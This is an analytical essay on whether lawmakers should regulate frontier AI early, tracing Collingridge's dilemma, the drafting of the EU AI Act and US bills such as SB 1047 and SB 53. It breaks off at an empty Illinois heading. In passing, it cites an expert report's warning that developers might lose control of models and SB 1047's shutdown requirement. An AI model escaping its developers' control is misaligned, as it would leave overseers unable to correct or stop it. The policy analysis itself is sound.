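# Early-window arguments in the case for frontier AI legislation

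## The Collingridge dilemma and the argument for legislating early

Since about 2020, lawmakers in the European Union and several American states have written laws aimed at artificial intelligence, and many have defended them with the early-window argument. It holds that a legislature should pass a law now, during the "early window" when AI is still new enough to steer easily, because the same control will be harder or impossible later. In a few years, according to this argument, businesses and schools will depend on AI, and its makers will have more money and more lobbyists to oppose new rules. People who make the argument often add that governments waited too long with social media.

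Opponents of early legislation agree that technologies become harder to change over time. But they argue that laws do too, so a legislature that acts before it understands a technology may lock in the wrong rules. Both sides can find support in David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, described what he called the dilemma of control in the preface to his book *The Social Control of Technology*: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is apparent, change "has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Nordmann 2010, *A forensics of wishing*).

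The first half of the dilemma is a lack of information. A new technology has few users and no settled form, so most of its social effects do not exist yet and cannot be studied. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that these effects appear as firms scale the technology up and people change their habits around it. Laboratory work can provide only some of the missing facts, since many of them concern how large numbers of people will behave.

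The second half of the dilemma is a problem of control, which Collingridge attributed to entrenchment. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that widespread technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing several. Owners and users also acquire an interest in keeping things as they are. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, draw further obstacles from his work: competition can push every rival to perfect the same design instead of trying another, experts grow attached to the technology they know, and large plants with long lead times are slow and costly to undo. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken.

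Collingridge's worked example, the "hedging circle", comes from energy planning. Planners see a shortage of electricity as the worst mistake they could make, so they forecast demand generously and build large central power stations to match. Consumers adjust to the plentiful power and demand rises, which seems to confirm the forecast, so the planners build again. Each time, another big station looks safer than smaller decentralized plants or better efficiency, because the planners weigh the consequences of a shortage far more heavily than those of a surplus. None of this requires lobbying. The circle also distorts the evidence, because a regulator who waits for demand figures will get figures that the earlier decision helped to produce.

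The book also discussed the history of the automobile, whose early critics worried about dust. A speaker in the House of Lords relayed a Royal Commission's view that dust from motor cars caused damage, discomfort and annoyance (UK Parliament, 1908). The Commission's three remedies were to redesign the car, treat the roads, or regulate speed. The complaint was fair and the remedies were sensible, but a motoring law built around dust would have missed most of the effects cars went on to have.

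Liebert and Schmidt observe that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, so anyone who says that the window for AI will close in two years, or that it closed in 2023, needs evidence from another source. Nordmann goes further and distrusts the search for a right moment. Such a moment would require people to know enough today about remote outcomes to turn them into intended ones, and he thinks they do not.

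### From the dilemma to a law

To get from Collingridge to a statute, the early-window argument needs four premises:

1. Serious harm from AI is plausible.
2. Control gets costlier with time.
3. Legislators can write a useful rule now.
4. Legislators can correct the rule if it proves mistaken.

Conclusion: they should legislate now.

Collingridge's dilemma supports only the second of these and counts against the third. In the version on page 19 of the book, which Genus and Stirling quote, early knowledge of a technology's harmful consequences is too thin "to warrant controlling its development". This means that the regulator lacks a good enough reason to act and would ordinarily hold off. A senator who mentions only the rising costs, or an opponent who mentions only the ignorance, oversimplifies the dilemma.

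The dilemma applies to harmless technologies, such as the ballpoint pen, as well as dangerous ones, so the first premise has to rest on evidence about AI itself. "Plausible" is also a hard standard to apply. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) warns that efforts to anticipate harm tend toward scenarios that are thrilling and very unlikely. His example is "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet. Eric Drexler, who came up with the scenario, later said that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention. Meanwhile, it had drawn regulators' attention away from less dramatic but more likely problems.

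The premise that technologies become harder to control over time has real exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, and in much of that record control got easier. Advocates of pollution limits often failed in their first one or two attempts. Their case became easier to win once the polluting activity had grown too large to dismiss as trivial and engineers had shown that cleaner methods worked at moderate cost. Nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the strongest instance of his dilemma, turned out to have a good safety record, partly because it was run by a small number of competent operators who could build in layers of backup.

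Catching up late counts as a success only if the damage in the meantime is gradual and reversible, a condition the same article places on its optimistic findings. It also classes risks from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" as hard to manage. That phrase fairly describes a general-purpose AI model, so the optimistic cases look like the wrong comparison for AI.

Legislators have the best chance of writing a useful early rule when a new technology does harm in a familiar way. A regulator can limit pollution from a new kind of factory without understanding the factory, because chemists already understand the pollutants. Some AI harms, such as fraud, are familiar in this way, but most of those that worry the drafters of frontier AI bills are not. Early guesses can go badly wrong. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) cites the Computer Fraud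 and Abuse Act, which the US Congress passed in 1984 and which, on a literal reading, threatened jail for sharing a password with one's spouse. It also cites the 2001 American moratorium on stem-cell research, after which the country fell behind in the field. One response is to make early laws require companies to disclose what they are doing, which takes much less foresight than telling them how to build.

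The case for legislating early also assumes that laws can be corrected later, the premise that speeches about the early window most easily overlook. European law on genetic engineering divided the work into contained use and deliberate release. According to *Synthetic biology regulation in Europe*, this made sense for the few applications of the time, but as the field matured, its products stopped fitting the two categories. The rules could be stretched to allow some of them into textile dye houses, at significant cost, but not to accommodate a biosensor that detects arsenic. Biofuels policy failed differently, because governments had acted but could not change course in time. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* describes policymakers who were too unsure about the fuels' sustainability to adapt their policies, while the sugar industry and others gained firm control of the technology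 and of the public account of its benefits.

Scholars also write of a "pacing problem", which Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. This seems like a reason to legislate early, but it is equally a reason to doubt that legislators will correct their mistakes, since a legislature too slow to keep up with AI is presumably too slow to update its own AI law.

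The premise that legislators can write a good rule early and the premise that they can correct it later can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma, which are to predict early which futures a technology might bring or to keep regulation agile enough to follow the evidence. Better prediction makes a good first rule more likely, and agility limits the harm from a bad one. Collingridge leaned toward agility and advised choosing decisions that stay easy to correct. A legislator who doubts both the forecast and the ability to correct the rule has a weak case for acting early, even if the technology is becoming harder to control.

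### Three ways to invoke the window

Lawmakers rarely lay out four premises in a floor speech. They and their allies invoke the early window in one of three ways, which differ in how much a listener can check.

Some advocates of early legislation cite Collingridge by name. The researchers Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) do so in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* to defend the EU AI Act. They quote both halves of the dilemma, so they have to explain how a law could act early without full knowledge. Their answer relies on features such as "sandboxes", supervised settings in which companies test AI systems before putting them on the market. Sandboxes may not be enough, but by citing the dilemma the researchers at least acknowledge the information problem.

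Others appeal to precedent, usually social media. Chesterman writes of the struggle to address its harms after "two decades of inaction", and Carvão and colleagues report that people who favor precaution trace the mental health crisis and democratic backsliding to liability protections and weak regulation of the platforms. Readers can examine whether earlier rules would have helped and whether AI resembles the older case. Carvão and colleagues also present the laissez-faire lesson that American policies of the 1990s made modern electronic commerce possible by shielding the internet from regulation. Both lessons come from overlapping periods of the same history, so either should be drawn with care. Even a perfect precedent could show only that waiting caused harm and made regulation harder, which would not establish that legislators now have a good rule to enact.

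The simplest version of the argument is that we must act now because soon it will be too late. Matthijs Maas, whose book on global AI governance Chesterman reviews, urges that "we" get AI governance right soon, "as we may not have many future chances to do so". Maas argues at length elsewhere in the 600-page book and also draws on Collingridge, but in a press release or a floor speech such a sentence often has to stand alone. The speaker is then asserting the strongest form of the premise that control becomes harder over time, and listeners can't test it unless the speaker also says what will close the window and roughly when. Chesterman objects to the "we" because it leaves unclear who has both the power to act and a reason to.

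A single speech can make all three appeals.

### The laws and their vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because "most capable" is hard to write into a statute, the state laws use a compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a legal duty applies. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, while the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts. Its weakness is that better methods keep getting more ability out of the same computation, so a model trained at a fixed threshold becomes more capable over time.

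A disclosure law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but does not set a safety standard. The public may learn that a company's plan is weak, but a weak plan alone does not break the law.

Preemption occurs when a higher level of government overrides state or local law. In the United States, Congress can preempt state AI laws, with or without putting a federal rule in their place. The moratorium that Congress debated in 2025 would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed period, or denied them federal money if they did.

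| Measure | Dates |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission proposed it in April 2021; in force since August 1, 2024, with duties starting in stages |
| California SB 1047 | Legislature passed it in August 2024; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024 |
| Federal moratorium proposal | House passed a ten-year version on May 22, 2025; Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on July 1, 2025 |
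| California SB 53 | Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Legislature passed it in June 2025; Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Became law in 2026 |

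## Europe's case for legislating before AI became entrenched

The EU AI Act was the first broad AI law from a major legislature, and its supporters argued that it came in time. The EU did start early, but the first draft, from April 2021, had no specific duties for general-purpose models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Two years later, those models dominated the debate.

Three institutions shaped the Act. The European Commission drafts EU legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, each amend the draft. They then negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues, mediated by the Commission.

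### A promise with a deadline

Ursula von der Leyen (2019), in *A Union that strives for more*, her program as candidate for Commission president, promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. Her argument about timing was largely industrial. She wrote that Europe might be too late to copy the giant American cloud companies but could still achieve "technological sovereignty" in some critical fields. She pointed to the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as a European standard that many other countries had followed. She also promised a Digital Services Act to update the rules for online platforms, so the Commission set out to legislate early on AI while catching up on platforms.

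At the time, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, found it hard to see how the Commission could meet the deadline, even with the work its expert group on AI had already done. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for digital policy, repeated the promise at her confirmation hearing but added that she would be careful not to over-regulate, according to Digital Watch's *Vestager promises EU ethical rules for AI*. A debate on AI in January 2020 filled the Parliament's chamber, as Dartford (2020) reported in *'Artificial Intelligence may be life or death for you,' says Vestager*.

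In February 2020, within the 100 days, the Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document with no legal force. It had two halves: an "ecosystem of excellence", meaning research and investment, and an "ecosystem of trust", meaning rules. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who became one of the Act's steadiest critics, complained in the plenary debate of June 13, 2023 that only the ecosystem of trust had made it into the bill (European Parliament, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023).

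The Commission proposed the law on April 21, 2021, almost 17 months after von der Leyen took office. It's hard to blame her for the delay, because a law written in 100 days would have rested on even less knowledge than the eventual proposal, which already had a large gap.

### What the 2021 proposal left out

The Commission sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Makers of high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, would have to check their data, document their design and allow for human oversight. Some systems, such as chatbots, would only have to tell people they were dealing with a machine. Most AI would face no new duties.

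This was a sensible way to legislate early because many of the harms, such as discrimination in hiring, were familiar long before employers used software to hire. In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, the Commission described its basic choices as comprehensive and future-proof.

But the scheme depended on each system having an "intended purpose", and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. The company that trains such a model may sell it to a bank, a school and a video game studio without designing it for any of them. Under the 2021 text, the duties would have fallen mainly on whoever turned the model into a high-risk product, even though often only the original developer knew how the model had been trained.

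OpenAI had released GPT-3, a general-purpose language model that could write essays and computer code, ten months before the proposal. But the drafters could not yet see what would happen when hundreds of millions of people used such a model, and Collingridge thought nobody could study that sort of effect in advance.

Vestager's own remarks show that regulating AI by its use was an awkward fit for the technology. In June 2023 she told the European Parliament that a focus on the use of technology was "the future-proof one". Ten months later, in *Speech by Executive Vice President Vestager on technology and politics*, Vestager (2024) described AI as a technology with enormous power "but no predefined purpose". If AI has no predefined purpose, a law organized around purposes was always going to need additional rules that didn't depend on them.

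### Adding general-purpose models after ChatGPT

The Council acted first. Its ministers adopted their position on December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, using a text that national diplomats had settled before the release. The text brought general-purpose AI into the law but left the Commission to decide later, after a consultation and an impact assessment, the difficult question of how the high-risk requirements should apply to it.

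Parliament went further, led by co-rapporteurs Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*, published by Benifei's party group, quotes him calling ChatGPT "a wake-up call" and claims credit for the group for extending the Act to such systems. Benifei told the European Parliament that the text had previously excluded them, which was true of the Commission's draft but less so of the Council's. Tudorache praised the foresight of those who had prepared the law, then admitted that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm".

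The new rules came quickly by EU standards. On May 11, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT appeared, Parliament's two lead committees approved them by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The full Parliament approved them on June 14 by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, and Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reports that trilogues began the same evening. Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act* called Parliament's text a significant departure from both earlier versions.

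The European Parliament wrote its new duties for "foundation models", general-purpose models that other companies build on. Developers would have to be open about the copyrighted material in their training data, give companies that built on a model information about its training, and guard against illegal output. Svenja Hahn, who negotiated for the liberal group, told Parliament that members had deliberately chosen quality standards over a ban or an automatic high-risk label.

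| Date | Step | Treatment of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No dedicated duties |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Included, but with the requirements left to a later Commission decision |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Dedicated duties for foundation models, with extra transparency for generative AI |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Transparency duties for all, stricter duties for the most powerful |

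A critic of early legislation can fairly say that the EU was lucky, because the bill was still a draft when ChatGPT arrived and legislators could fix it with an amendment in committee. If Parliament and the Council had rushed the 2021 text into law, they would have had to reopen a statute that companies were already spending money to comply with.

Supporters of the Act can reply that Parliament could fix the bill so fast only because it had started early. By 2023 it had run a special committee on AI, and its negotiators were working through some 3,300 amendments. Vestager told the European Parliament that a deal on general-purpose AI would have been impossible "for the unprepared". Tudorache similarly said in Axios' *An EU lawmaker reflects on a trip to Washington* (2023) that the US Senate was holding conversations that Europeans had held three years earlier.

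This is a good reply, but it supports starting work on a law early rather than enacting one early. The EU started work in 2019 and enacted the Act only in 2024, which gave it time to fix the problems in the first draft.

### Platforms as the cautionary tale

Vestager made the fullest version of the early-window argument in that 2024 speech, which she gave at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton a month after Parliament's final vote. She said of the large online platforms, "I think we probably came to this problem too late". The EU was now trying to reverse entrenched harms and did not want to repeat the mistake with AI, so "This time, we acted early on," she said. She also gave a reason to think the window for AI is shorter. By her figures, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in 60 days, while Instagram needed more than two years.

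Vestager concluded by comparing the moment to the period when governments were setting up the International Atomic Energy Agency. "When it comes to digital, this is our 1955", she said. In *AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer*, an Axios interview after the speech, she explained that by then the consequences of doing nothing about nuclear safety had become too serious for any country to ignore. But 1955 was ten years after Hiroshima, and several countries already had the bomb. Governments were catching up with nuclear technology, which makes it an odd precedent for a claim to have acted early.

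Tudorache drew a different lesson from the platforms. When Axios asked him about the comparison in September 2023, he accepted it, but said the EU had passed the GDPR "quite early on" and then trusted a voluntary code of conduct to deal with misinformation. Six or seven years later, he said, lawmakers realized that voluntary compliance alone achieved nothing. On this account, the mistake was choosing a weak instrument, not simply waiting. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had said that the EU moved too fast on AI, but Tudorache answered that it had moved "just in time".

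Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, also thought that governments had failed to control the platforms. His *Speech by Commissioner Breton on the Digital Services Act* described the attack on the US Capitol as the culmination of years of uncontrolled hate speech and incitement. When he defended the AI Act in the European Parliament in June 2023, he listed it and the platform laws as parts of one program, but he didn't use the platforms as a warning. He said that Europe had anticipated the problem and had worked on AI rules since 2021, without waiting for the recent public appeals.

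Benifei's argument barely relied on an early window. He said in the same debate that the Act responded to existing risks rather than futuristic ones, and his examples included biometric surveillance cameras that misidentify women and people who aren't white. If a harm already exists and legislators understand it, the case for a law doesn't depend on how hard control will be in ten years. This argument can support much of the original Act, but it can only partly support the duties for general-purpose models, because lawmakers had seen only a few months of ChatGPT when they wrote them.

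Other members did compare AI with platforms. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024) for March 12 records the last debate before the final vote. In it, the Spanish conservative Pablo Arias Echeverría said that the EU's two big platform laws were necessary but had come late, and that the AI Act showed Europe had learned from its mistakes. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called the Act a timely attempt "to control the future developments before they control us". Georg Riekeles, a European policy analyst, testified to Canadian legislators a week after the December 2023 agreement. He said that the platform laws were coming "10 years late" and blamed lawmakers' faith in self-regulation, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

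Anders Vistisen, a Danish member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, drew the opposite lesson from Europe's experience with platforms, which he saw as a warning about regulating badly. He told the European Parliament in 2023 that earlier rules had been too hard on the technology giants and had pushed them into censorship, and he wanted AI regulation to protect free speech better.

None of these politicians named Collingridge in the speeches and interviews discussed here, although Vestager's Princeton speech contains both halves of the idea that control gets harder. Nobody in the June 2023 debate mentioned him or argued that the EU had regulated platforms too late. Showing that he appears in no official document would also require searching the drafts, impact assessments and amendments. In the speeches, politicians used the example of social media to make the argument and said little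 about the ignorance that Collingridge thought came with acting early.

The remarks by Tudorache, Arias Echeverría and Vestager are good evidence of how supporters justified the Act but weaker evidence of why the Commission wrote it, because all three spoke more than two years after the Commission published its proposal.

### The case against binding rules for foundation models

Many of the Act's critics were concerned about a different early window, Europe's chance to build an AI industry. Philippe Olivier, a French member of Identity and Democracy, told the European Parliament in 2023 that every passing day made Europe's technological lag harder to make up. Voss told the Parliament in March 2024 that the law would suit a leading AI nation, "which we are not", and worried that the EU would become the world's parking-ticket office. Hahn, who had helped to negotiate the Act, said at the same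 sitting that the Act's remaining bureaucracy would be easier for Big Tech to bear than for small companies. If she was right, an early law could speed up the entrenchment it was supposed to prevent.

Opposition also came from the left. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of The Left group, thought the Commission's leaders had been so eager to be first that they accepted a bad text, which allowed biometric surveillance. She told the European Parliament that coming second would be better than showing the world that spying on citizens was acceptable.

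Business made its main intervention on June 30, 2023, two weeks after Parliament's vote, when more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus signed an open letter against the new rules for foundation models. They argued that too little was known about the real risks of generative AI, or how companies would use it and make money from it, for the law to state more than broad principles. They wanted a specialist body to work out the details and adjust them as the technology changed. They said detailed duties would bring high compliance costs and legal risks, and would drive innovative companies and investors out of Europe without dealing with the actual dangers.

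This argument is the information half of Collingridge's dilemma, and the signatories' financial stake doesn't make it wrong. Tudorache replied that they could not have read the text carefully, because it already contained their concrete suggestions: industry-led standards, a governance body that would listen to companies, and light transparency rules. He had a point about those provisions, but Parliament also wanted binding duties on every foundation model, and the executives objected to those duties.

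The most serious challenge came in November 2023, weeks before the final trilogue, when France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing what they called untested norms for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Each developer would publish model cards describing what a model can do, where it fails and how the developer tested it. A public body could help write guidelines and check the cards. The EU would impose no sanctions at first but could add them later if companies kept breaking the code.

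The paper had strong arguments. Its central claim was that the risks lie in the uses of AI rather than in the technology itself. This principle was behind the Commission's own proposal, and many of the Act's supporters had praised it. The three governments could say they were defending the Act's design against a late addition. They could also point out that nobody had much experience testing foundation models for dangers, so any legal standard would be partly a guess. A code is also easier to change than a statute, which fits Collingridge's advice.

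Legislation could also hurt Europe's own AI companies. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies trying to build models in competition with much richer American rivals. A fixed compliance cost that Google could easily absorb might put one of them out of business, leaving Europe with rules for an industry based almost entirely elsewhere.

Tudorache had already given the best answer two months earlier, when he told Axios that the misinformation code had failed. The three-country plan depended on governments adding sanctions later, when the developers would be larger and more useful to the economy. According to the early-window argument, that is when governments would find it hardest to act. Benifei had warned the European Parliament in June that voluntary codes were useful only if nobody tried to use them in place of binding rules. In November even Voss rejected the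 three-country paper, arguing that any minimum standard for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information sharing, which Parliament was already asking for.

Vestager answered the economic objection after the Act was in force. *Beware 'whatever it takes' approach in policing AI revolution, EU's Vestager warns* (Crofts and Newman, October 2024) reported her view that Europe's lack of a proper capital market held back growth more than regulation did. She saw great potential for productivity in AI but thought "we do have time to do it in a proper way". So Vestager thought Europe had little time to regulate AI but plenty of time to adopt it. Olivier thought nearly the reverse, and neither offered much evidence for the timing.

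Carlo Fidanza, an Italian conservative, conceded to the European Parliament in 2023 that people who thought the EU had gone too far and too soon were "perhaps" right. He still thought it essential to keep open the window for governing future advances, because otherwise Europe would soon be chasing global giants that had moved ahead faster. A legislator can honestly hold this position while doubting the details of the bill, provided that somebody can fix them later.

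### The December 2023 agreement

The final trilogue ended on December 8, 2023, after 38 hours by Breton's count, or 37 according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024). The negotiators agreed on basic transparency requirements for developers of all general-purpose models and stricter requirements for those whose models were powerful enough to pose systemic risks. Breton told the European Parliament in March 2024 that the initiative had come from Parliament, and that an AI law without measures on large general-purpose models would not have worked. His own Commission's 2021 proposal had not included such measures.

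The three governments did get some of what they wanted. Under the final Act, developers can show that they comply by following codes of practice, but their duties are binding and the Commission can fine companies that ignore them. The stricter duties apply only to the top group of models. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who negotiated for her group, said in the same debate that she had wanted mandatory testing for all large language models.

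Parliament approved the agreement on March 13, 2024, by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, but most of the duties would not apply for some time. Although officials had insisted that voluntary promises were no substitute for law, the Commission had set up a voluntary AI Pact for the interim, under which organizations promised to follow the main provisions early. Breton said that more than 350 had joined.

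On the eve of the vote, Tudorache, the Act's co-author, told the European Parliament that the Act's governance must be ready for "quantum leaps" in AI. Voss, a critic of the Act, likewise said that, unlike other laws, it would need fast answers and adjustments as problems appeared. Seven months later, Vestager told Crofts and Newman that the Act was an "excellent start" and did not yet need changing.

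## The social media lesson in American frontier AI bills

On May 16, 2023, five days after two European Parliament committees approved rules for foundation models, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on what Congress should do about AI. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired it, opened with a recording in which a synthetic version of his voice warned about what happens "when technology outpaces regulation". He then explained that ChatGPT had written the words and that software trained on his floor speeches had produced the voice.

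Blumenthal said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

Over the next three years, sponsors of state AI bills made the same comparison. They also came to rely on the arguments that AI was already doing harm and that Congress would not address it. Both are reasons for a state to pass a law, but neither is evidence that control will be harder later.

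### What the senators regretted

Several senators shared Blumenthal's regret but named different mistakes. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, regretted the delay and said "We cannot afford to be as late" with generative AI, because its consequences would exceed those of social media by orders of magnitude. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, blamed a deliberate choice to give a new industry "some breathing space and see what happens". A week earlier, his committee had approved four bills on the abuse of children online, an issue he said had waited almost two decades.

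Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, objected to Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 and which protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. He described a mother who complains three times to a company that bullies are using its app to torment her child. She gets no response, the child commits suicide, and she can't sue. His complaint is about immunity, and it would be just as strong if Congress had granted that immunity twenty years later.

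Section 230 was also an early law, which Congress wrote while the industry was young and then found very hard to undo. Blumenthal recalled that when he had proposed abolishing it some 15 years before the hearing, people considered the idea "completely unrealistic". So the senators' regret was partly about an early rule that nobody had managed to correct.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified, came closest to Collingridge's idea of entrenchment. He said that with social media, many "unfortunate decisions got locked in", and that choices about AI could have effects for decades or even centuries. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. He thought the answer "has not yet been written" and was partly up to Congress.

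The senators also doubted that Congress could regulate AI well. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might enthusiastically regulate it anyway. Durbin said the founders had designed the Senate to "slow things down". Peter Welch of Vermont wanted a specialized agency because he had concluded that Congress could not possibly keep up with technology. Graham wanted one too, and joked that an agency smarter and more nimble than Congress "should be easy to create".

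The case for legislating early assumes that somebody can correct the law later. An agency would have made that easier, because it could change its rules without waiting for a new statute, but Congress didn't create one. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had supported an agency with the power to license the most capable models, although he warned the senators that "this is not social media" and needed a different response.

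Senator Richard Blumenthal based his argument partly on harms that had already occurred. In the same opening statement in which he urged Congress to act before the risks became real, he listed harms that "we've seen" already, including housing discrimination, voice cloning and the harassment of women. Two months later he described the mistake on social media as "to delay and disregard the danger", but said of AI's future that "It's here and now", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

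Blumenthal's clearest statement that control gets harder came that September, when he said that if Congress let this horse out of the barn, it would be "even more difficult to contain than social media" (Senator Richard Blumenthal's office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). A year later, at a 2024 hearing, he drew a different lesson from the experience of social media, which he summed up as "don't trust big tech" (Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*). That advice would be equally good in any year, so it doesn't help decide when to legislate.

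### Foresight in SB 294 and SB 1047

In the same month as Blumenthal's remark about the horse, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, announced California's first frontier AI bill. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, contains the best-known version of the social media argument. Wiener said society had made a mistake by letting social media spread widely "without first evaluating the risks and putting guardrails in place", and that repeating it with AI "would be far more costly". He wanted California to get ahead of the risks and "not play catch up when it may be too late".

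"Too late" can mean that the damage has already happened, or that the technology has become too entrenched to control. Only the second meaning supports an early-window argument. Preventing damage requires acting before it happens, but that doesn't imply that acting will be harder next year than it is today. Wiener mostly meant the first. His office wrote that AI was too important "to wait to react until risks have already been realized". Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts who endorsed the bill, similarly called it "unacceptably dangerous" to regulate advanced AI only after the harms arrive.

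The announcement did give a reason to hurry. Analysts had found that the computation behind the largest AI systems doubled roughly every 3.4 months for much of the previous decade, and Wiener's office expected new abilities to appear suddenly as a result. If so, legislators might have little time left before the first serious accident or attack. But an earlier threat of harm doesn't show that a law would be harder to impose in 2026 than in 2023. The office came close to saying this when it wrote that good policy could contain the risks "at low cost", but it did not explain why the cost would rise.

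The comparison also came a little late for chatbots. Wiener thought society should have evaluated social media before people adopted it widely, but by September 2023 ChatGPT had been on the market for ten months and had well over 100 million users. His argument works better for models that nobody had built yet, which were the ones he most wanted to regulate.

SB 294 was an "intent bill", which stated what the legislature planned to do and could not become law in that form. It outlined duties to test advanced models, tell the state about safety plans, and accept liability for foreseeable harm. Wiener said publishing text was the best way to get feedback, and he planned to spend the fall revising it. This was a sensible way to act early despite limited knowledge, since mistakes in an intent bill harm nobody.

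The full bill, SB 1047, followed in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. When Wiener defended it to reporters that August, he still spoke of foresight, saying the bill would help California "get ahead of the risks". *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported that he also said California had often stepped in "to fill the void left by Congressional inaction", citing data privacy and social media as examples. Social media now served both as an example of a technology that governments had regulated too late and as proof that Washington wouldn't regulate the next one.

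The Los Angeles Times editorial *Why California should lead on AI regulation*, which supported the bill, combined the two claims in the same way. The editors asked when the right time was to regulate a new technology, and whether it could be brought back under control "after the technology is rolled out". They said lawmakers were "still playing catch-up" on privacy and social media. They called Congress unable or unwilling to regulate big technology companies, and suggested that a California law could serve as a backstop until it did.

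The editors added, as evidence about entrenchment, that technology leaders had a habit of welcoming regulation in public and then lobbying hard against specific proposals. OpenAI looked like an example. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but in August 2024 his company opposed a California bill that required no license. OpenAI could fairly answer that it had always wanted federal rules, and it told California to leave the matter to Congress. But Congress was not writing such rules.

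The argument for acting early had an obvious weakness, because the harms it sought to prevent had not yet happened. Eight members of Congress from California complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks" and wanted legislators to deal with the deepfakes that were already hurting people. The *Times* replied that bills against current misuse did not remove the need to prevent future harm. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September.

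### SB 53 and the turn to evidence

When Senator Scott Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, he had a better answer to the charge that the risks were hypothetical. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, which his office issued after the legislature passed the bill, quotes the report of the expert group that Newsom had set up after his veto, and does not mention social media. The group wrote that evidence had grown, even in the few months since its March draft, that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and that developers might lose control of the models. It pointed to the companies' own reports of sudden jumps in their models' abilities.

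Wiener's office also argued that SB 53 would turn promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made into law. Writing those promises into law needed much less foresight than SB 294, because companies had tried the practices and knew roughly what they cost. But this argument made the bill look less urgent. If developers were already testing their models and writing safety plans, a legislator could ask what California would lose by waiting another year. The office answered that a law would create a level playing field and more accountability, which are good reasons for a law but would still apply in 2027.

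Some of the bill's supporters valued it mainly as a source of information. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, said it would help provide "the evidence we need to make informed policy decisions about AI". He saw early legislation as a way to reduce Collingridge's information problem. If legislators know too little about frontier models, partly because the companies keep the knowledge to themselves, waiting won't necessarily teach them much.

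New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, a Democrat, sponsored it in the Assembly. The act aimed to prevent "critical harm" from models that cost more than $100 million or exceed a set amount of computing power, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). To make an early-window argument from that aim, a supporter would also have to show why New York could not impose the same duties as easily in 2028.

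### Illinois in 2026

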